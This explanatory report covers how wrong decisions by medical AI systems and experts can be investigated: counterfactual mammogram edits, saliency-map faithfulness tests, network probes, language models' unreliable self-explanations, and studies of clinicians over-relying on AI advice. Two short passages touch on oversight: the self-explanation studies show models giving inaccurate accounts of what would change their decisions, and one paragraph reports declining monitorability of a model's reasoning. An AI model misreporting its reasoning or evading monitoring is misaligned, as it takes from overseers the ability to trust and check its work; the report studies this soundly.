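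4. Did either of them learn from a different kind of case? Compare the predictions of both with recent outcomes in the place where the disagreement arose. A system that does badly there is in error, however well it performed elsewhere, and the same is true of an expert.
5. Which cue led to each answer? Change the suspected cue and leave the rest of the case alone. If removing a chest drain from the image changes the system's diagnosis of an untreated lung, the error is the system's. If experts judge the same file differently when it has an out-of-state address, and the address predicts nothing, the error is theirs.
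6. If the cause is still unclear, who has been right more often when the two disagreed about cases like this? Count the cases with reliable outcomes, and allow for outcomes that the decision itself prevented anyone from seeing. The one with the worse record is more likely to be in error. If there are too few outcomes to tell, the analyst should record the disagreement as unresolved and not count it against either of them.

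## Can a wrong decision be explained, and do experts catch it?

To correct a wrong decision, or to judge whether an expert should have overruled it, someone has to find out what produced it. Suppose a clinic recalls women whose mammograms an AI system scores at 0.50 or more. The system gives one woman's mammogram 0.30, and a year later doctors find a tumour that was already visible on the image. To look for the reason, an engineer can change the image and run the system again, mark the parts of the image that affected the score, examine the numbers inside the network, or, if the system writes text, read its stated reasons. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it identifies what determined the output. A convincing explanation may not be faithful, so it needs testing.

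### Changing the input

The engineer can edit the woman's mammogram and score it again. These results are invented:

| Edit | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| Replace the tumour with ordinary tissue | 0.28 |
| Darken the dense tissue around the tumour | 0.57 |
| Remove a biopsy clip from elsewhere in the breast | 0.30 |

The tumour contributed almost nothing to the score, and the clip contributed nothing. Darkening the surrounding tissue reverses the decision, so that tissue probably hid the tumour, which also looks white on a mammogram. An edit that reverses a decision is a counterfactual, and researchers usually look for the smallest one:

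x′ = the input closest to x for which f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Here x is the original case and f(x) is the system's decision on it. Anyone with access to the system can repeat the test and get the same result, which is the method's strength. But several different edits may reverse the same decision, so none of them is the only reason for it. The system may also be reacting to the editing if the edited image looks unlike any real mammogram.

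One safeguard is to repeat the edit elsewhere in the image and compare the effects. In *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, Jaheen (2026) filled in cancers on 1,276 mammogram images with the surrounding tissue and measured how much the scores from three types of network fell. He then subtracted the average fall from filling in areas of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. The networks relied less on the cancer in dense breasts, by 0.34 on the logit scale (enough to lower a score from 0.50 to 0.42), or by 0.24 after he adjusted for differences in the kinds of cancer. The images came from old film, and radiologists had found a lesion in every one, so the study leaves out cancers that dense tissue hid completely.

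### Heat maps

A saliency map is a heat map showing which parts of an image most influenced the output. The simplest method, occlusion, blurs a small window of the image, records how far the cancer score falls, then moves the window and repeats. Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, estimates each region's influence from how strongly the score depends on signals in a late layer of the network.

If the map is bright over the missed tumour, the system may have detected it but given it too little weight, as van Winkel and colleagues suspected of many AI misses. If the map is dark there, the system may not have detected the tumour. Both interpretations assume that the map accurately reflects how the system reached its decision.

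Jaheen checked whether the brightest point of each map lay within 5 mm of the cancer. Grad-CAM's maps met this standard for 44% of cancers in dense breasts and 58% in other breasts. Much of this gap came from differences in the kinds of cancer. Calcifications, which the maps located less well than solid masses, were more common in dense breasts. Adjusting for such differences cut the gap from 14.1 to 7.6 percentage points, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant once Jaheen corrected for the number of tests. Doctors shown these maps would still get worse ones for women with dense breasts, whose mammograms are already the hardest to read.

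This test compares the map with a radiologist's outline of the cancer, not with what the network used. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) gives the example of a set of brain scans in which information from outside the tumour is enough to predict the tumour's type. A map centred on the tumour could make a classifier look sound even if the classifier relied on a shortcut, as the networks that detected chest drains did.

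Researchers test a map's faithfulness by removing the parts of the image it ranks highest and measuring how quickly the system's confidence falls. In 94% to 99% of images in Jaheen's study, removing the highest-ranked pixels first lowered confidence more than removing the lowest-ranked pixels first. Most maps therefore contained some information about what the networks used, though a map can pass this test and still miss much of it.

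The result also depends on how researchers remove parts of the image. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared several kinds of map on 116 breast MRI scans. They removed small patches in the order each map ranked them and averaged the network's confidence over the course of the removal. A lower average means a more faithful map.

| Order of removal | Patches painted black | Network made to ignore patches |
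|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

With black patches, neither map does much better than a random order. The black patches probably disrupt the network so much that its confidence collapses whichever ones come first. When the network ignores the patches, both maps are clearly better than random. A developer could therefore approve or reject the same map depending on the test. The network was right on only 57% of the scans, so the ranking of methods may differ for a more accurate network.

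### Looking inside the network

A network turns an image into successive layers of numbers, called its internal representation. To find out whether these layers contain information about the missed tumour, researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, on the numbers from a single layer to distinguish scans with tumours from scans without. If probes detect the woman's tumour in an early layer but not in a late one, the network may have registered the tumour and then lost that information.

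A successful probe shows that the information was present, but not that the network used it. Researchers can test whether it did by replacing some of the network's internal numbers with those from a similar scan on which it found the cancer. If the score then rises above the threshold, those numbers affect the decision. Without this test, an internal difference is only a clue to where to look, as with the few channels in KataGo's network that responded to completed rings.

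Vision transformers have attention weights, which look easier to interpret. These weights set how much each part of the image contributes to the next step of the calculation, and researchers often display them as a heat map. Poolpol and colleagues tested two such maps, which scored 0.407 and 0.413, better than the random order (0.512) but worse than Grad-CAM (0.336).

One reason is that attention weights don't distinguish evidence for cancer from evidence against it. When Poolpol and colleagues removed that distinction from the other methods too, the best of them scored 0.403, about the same as the attention maps. High attention on the missed tumour would show that the network used that part of the image, but not whether it made the network more or less likely to recommend recalling the woman.

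### The model's own account

The mammogram classifier produces only a score, but a language model shown the same image could write that it saw "dense but normal tissue". That explanation is another output of the model and may not describe how the model reached its decision. One test is to ask the model what change would have reversed the decision, make that change, and give it the new case in a separate conversation.

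*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) did this with seven models, including OpenAI's o3. The models predicted whether a person had heart disease, whether a person earned more than $50,000, and whether a house cost more than $1.5 million. Each case had only two to four features, such as age and blood pressure, so the researchers could collect a model's prediction for every combination of values and find the smallest change that would reverse a given prediction.

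When o3 was free to suggest any change, its suggestions always reversed its decision, but they were much larger than necessary. On heart disease, they overshot by an average of half the full range of cases. When o3 was asked how a cheaper house could have passed $1.5 million, it often described the largest house possible, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. Such a house would pass, but this explains little about why o3 rejected the original one. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models usually suggested one too small to reverse the decision. On the income question, the average share of suggestions that worked fell from 97% to 36%.

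A doctor who relied on such an answer might wrongly tell a patient that lowering his blood pressure by ten points would change the model's assessment. In a check on one model, 91.4% of the failed suggestions still failed under all 50 rewordings of the task, so random variation in the model's decisions does not explain the failures.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about large models in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They asked ten models to change a text, such as a film review, just enough to reverse their own classification of it. Each doubling of model size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in the share of edits that reversed the classification. Larger models were also more likely to change the words that people had marked as relevant.

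Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success. The two results are compatible because Kalyvas and colleagues did not compare each edit with the smallest one that would have worked. Larger models may be better at finding a change that reverses a decision but no better at finding the smallest such change. Both studies used models that are now old.

Kalyvas and colleagues also had the models identify the key evidence before editing it. The edits became smaller and closer to what people had marked as relevant, but fewer of them reversed the decision. A developer who revises explanations based on which ones people find convincing could therefore make them less faithful.

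These tests measure how well a model predicts its own behaviour, not whether the reasoning it writes before an answer produced that answer. Researchers can test that by altering the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. Developers also read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

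### Experts reconstruct their reasons too

A radiologist who missed a tumour can give reasons that a heat map cannot show, such as being interrupted or finding that the previous year's image looked the same. *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a review, notes that doctors are trained to explain their reasoning to each other when they disagree, which can expose errors and blind spots on both sides. It is less clear how a doctor should weigh an algorithm's suggestion that conflicts with her own judgment.

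The radiologist's account may still be a reconstruction, affected by hindsight. Most of the radiologists who missed the gorilla on a chest scan had looked straight at it, so they could not have explained why they didn't notice it.

Experts can also misjudge what influenced them. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites research in which clinicians said they were sceptical of AI advice but relied on it anyway. It also describes a study in which the type of explanation changed how much clinicians relied on an AI system, though they were largely unaware of this.

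Researchers can also test experts' reasons by changing the input. Because an expert may remember the first version, researchers give different versions to different people, as Caplan, Posner and Cheney did with anaesthetists. This shows what influences experts on average, but not why a particular expert reached a particular verdict. A single wrong decision is therefore easier to investigate in this way when a program made it.

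### Doctors who trusted a wrong label

Explanations matter less if doctors can recognize a wrong decision from its results. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 105 and 118 people recruited through Prolific who said they were practising doctors. Each doctor treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An "AI" had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the doctor chose whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

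The labels were meaningless. The drug worked equally well for both groups in the first experiment and had no effect on either in the second. Afterwards, the doctors rated its effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it. The overall recovery rates in the table can be calculated from the other figures.

| | Experiment 1, "high" | Experiment 1, "low" | Experiment 2, "high" | Experiment 2, "low" |
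|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share given the drug | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Expected recovery overall | 65% | 48% | 70% | 70% |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Doctors' average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, the doctors' choices made the labels look right. They gave the drug to more of the "high" patients, so more of those patients recovered. This resembles the self-fulfilling predictions in intensive care, except that these doctors had the information to detect the problem by comparing only the patients who had taken the drug, who recovered equally often in both groups. That comparison was hard for any one doctor because each gave the drug to only about 27 "high" patients and 17 "low" ones. With such small numbers, chance alone could easily produce a difference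 of 14 points.

Chance is a less plausible explanation for the second experiment. A typical doctor saw about 35 patients who took the drug and 25 who didn't, both groups equally likely to recover, and still rated the drug as moderately effective or better. In both experiments, the average rating for "high" patients was close to 70, the percentage who recovered after taking the drug. Many doctors may have reported that rate without subtracting the recoveries that would have happened anyway. This would explain the high rating but not the 20-point gap between the two labels. Vinas and colleagues also found that the more often doctors used the useless drug, the more effective they thought it was.

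In the first experiment, doctors who considered the AI reliable were not detectably more influenced by its labels than doctors who did not, so a hospital could not assume that staff who call themselves sceptical are safe from this error.

The task was much simpler than medical practice. The doctors had no medical history or test results for the patients. They also did not know whether anyone had validated the AI system, though Vinas and colleagues think they probably assumed someone had. The doctors' professional status was self-reported. Because no group received the same labels from a human specialist, the experiments do not show that AI has any special authority, and a respected colleague's labels might have misled the doctors just as much.

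*Augmentation or erosion* describes a reader study that was closer to clinical work. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The suggestions' error rate was deliberately high and the AI system was simulated, so these figures are not an estimate of how many cancers a clinic would miss.

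### Raters who noticed errors but kept their scores

Experts may resist wrong advice better when they have already made their own judgement. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested this with 12 raters who had teaching experience. The raters scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, recorded how much they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had deliberately changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, but told the raters only that the AI could be wrong.

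The raters disagreed with 44% of the 26 planted errors that the researchers counted as valid, and with 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught larger errors more often: 55% of four-point errors, compared with 29% of two-point errors. They also caught a larger share of errors when a video's score was too high (51%) than when it was too low (40%).

How useful such objections are depends on how often the AI is wrong. If 10 of its 100 scores were wrong and a person checked them as well as these raters did, she would object to about four of the wrong scores and nine of the 90 correct ones. About two-thirds of her objections would therefore be mistaken. If her employer then told her to object less often, she would also catch fewer of the AI's errors.

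The raters changed their scores in 21% of cases where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% of cases where it was correct. Because they seldom changed their scores, only about 11 of 312 ratings moved towards a false score. Raters whose first score was right had no reason to change it.

Reluctance to revise can also preserve an expert's mistake. In a video about cell division, all 12 raters missed that the narrator had placed DNA replication in the wrong phase, but the AI flagged it. When Dong and colleagues excluded the planted errors, they found that the raters' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after the raters saw the AI's scores. However, one researcher had set the reference scores partly by using the AI's comments. When the reference scores were set without those comments, the improvement was only 0.05 to 0.10 points. No group scored the videos twice without AI, so some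 of the improvement may also have come from practice.

### Do explanations help people catch errors?

An explanation can reveal that a system's advice rests on a bad reason, as when a heat map shows that the system has mistaken a biopsy clip for cancer. It can also make wrong advice more persuasive. Researchers can't distinguish these effects by measuring only trust or overall accuracy, so they need separate results for correct and incorrect advice.

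In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised the share of people who followed correct AI advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share who overrode incorrect advice was 40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Taken at face value, the two changes would raise accuracy by about three points if the AI were right 80% of the time and lower it by about one point if the AI were right 20% of the time. The explanations helped because people followed the AI more often and its advice was mostly correct. People did not become better at noticing incorrect advice.

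A larger study tested 457 hospital clinicians on patients with acute respiratory failure. Their usual diagnostic accuracy was about 73%, according to Clinical Lab Products. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when the clinicians worked with a deliberately biased AI system that explained its predictions. The explanations did not help them recognize the bias, but they may not have caused the fall, because wrong advice can lower accuracy even without an explanation.

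Other trials found a benefit. In a question-answering task, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. Such explanations give people something to check. For example, a doctor told that a scan shows "a 9 mm mass in the upper left breast" knows where to look, which she wouldn't if told only that it shows "features consistent with malignancy".

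*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviewed studies of explanations such as heat maps and found mixed results. Trust or confidence increased in 24 of 33 assessments, and diagnostic performance improved in 23 of 34 studies. In one study, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% with explanations based on similar examples. In another, emergency doctors did not change their diagnoses. The improvements may not be due to the explanations, because a study that compares doctors working alone with doctors who receive both a prediction and an explanation cannot show which of the two helped.

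*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of a wider range of systems, found that explanations made clinicians accept more incorrect advice in some studies but lowered trust when the advice was wrong in others.

Experience may account for some of the difference. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on skin conditions in which laypeople who saw explanations relied too much on the AI, while experienced doctors resisted incorrect advice better. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that order also matters, with doctors deferring more when they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own judgement, especially when it came with a language model's explanation.

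People can also rely on AI too little. Another review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, covered 57 studies, ten of which described over-reliance or related biases. Others found that clinicians dismissed alerts, or lost trust sharply after seeing an AI system make a mistake, even when its overall performance was as good as expected. A warning that only made doctors more suspicious could therefore lead them to reject correct advice instead of accepting wrong advice.

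*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the remedies into those that make people weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand when the system is reliable. A clinic could apply the first by hiding the AI's score until the radiologist has recorded her own. This takes more time, and she would first search the image without the system's marks to guide her. For the second, *Do as AI say*, a study of how doctors respond to advice, suggests training with selected cases that show the system's strengths and weaknesses. For a mammogram system, these could include surgical scars that it wrongly marks and small tumours that it scores too low.
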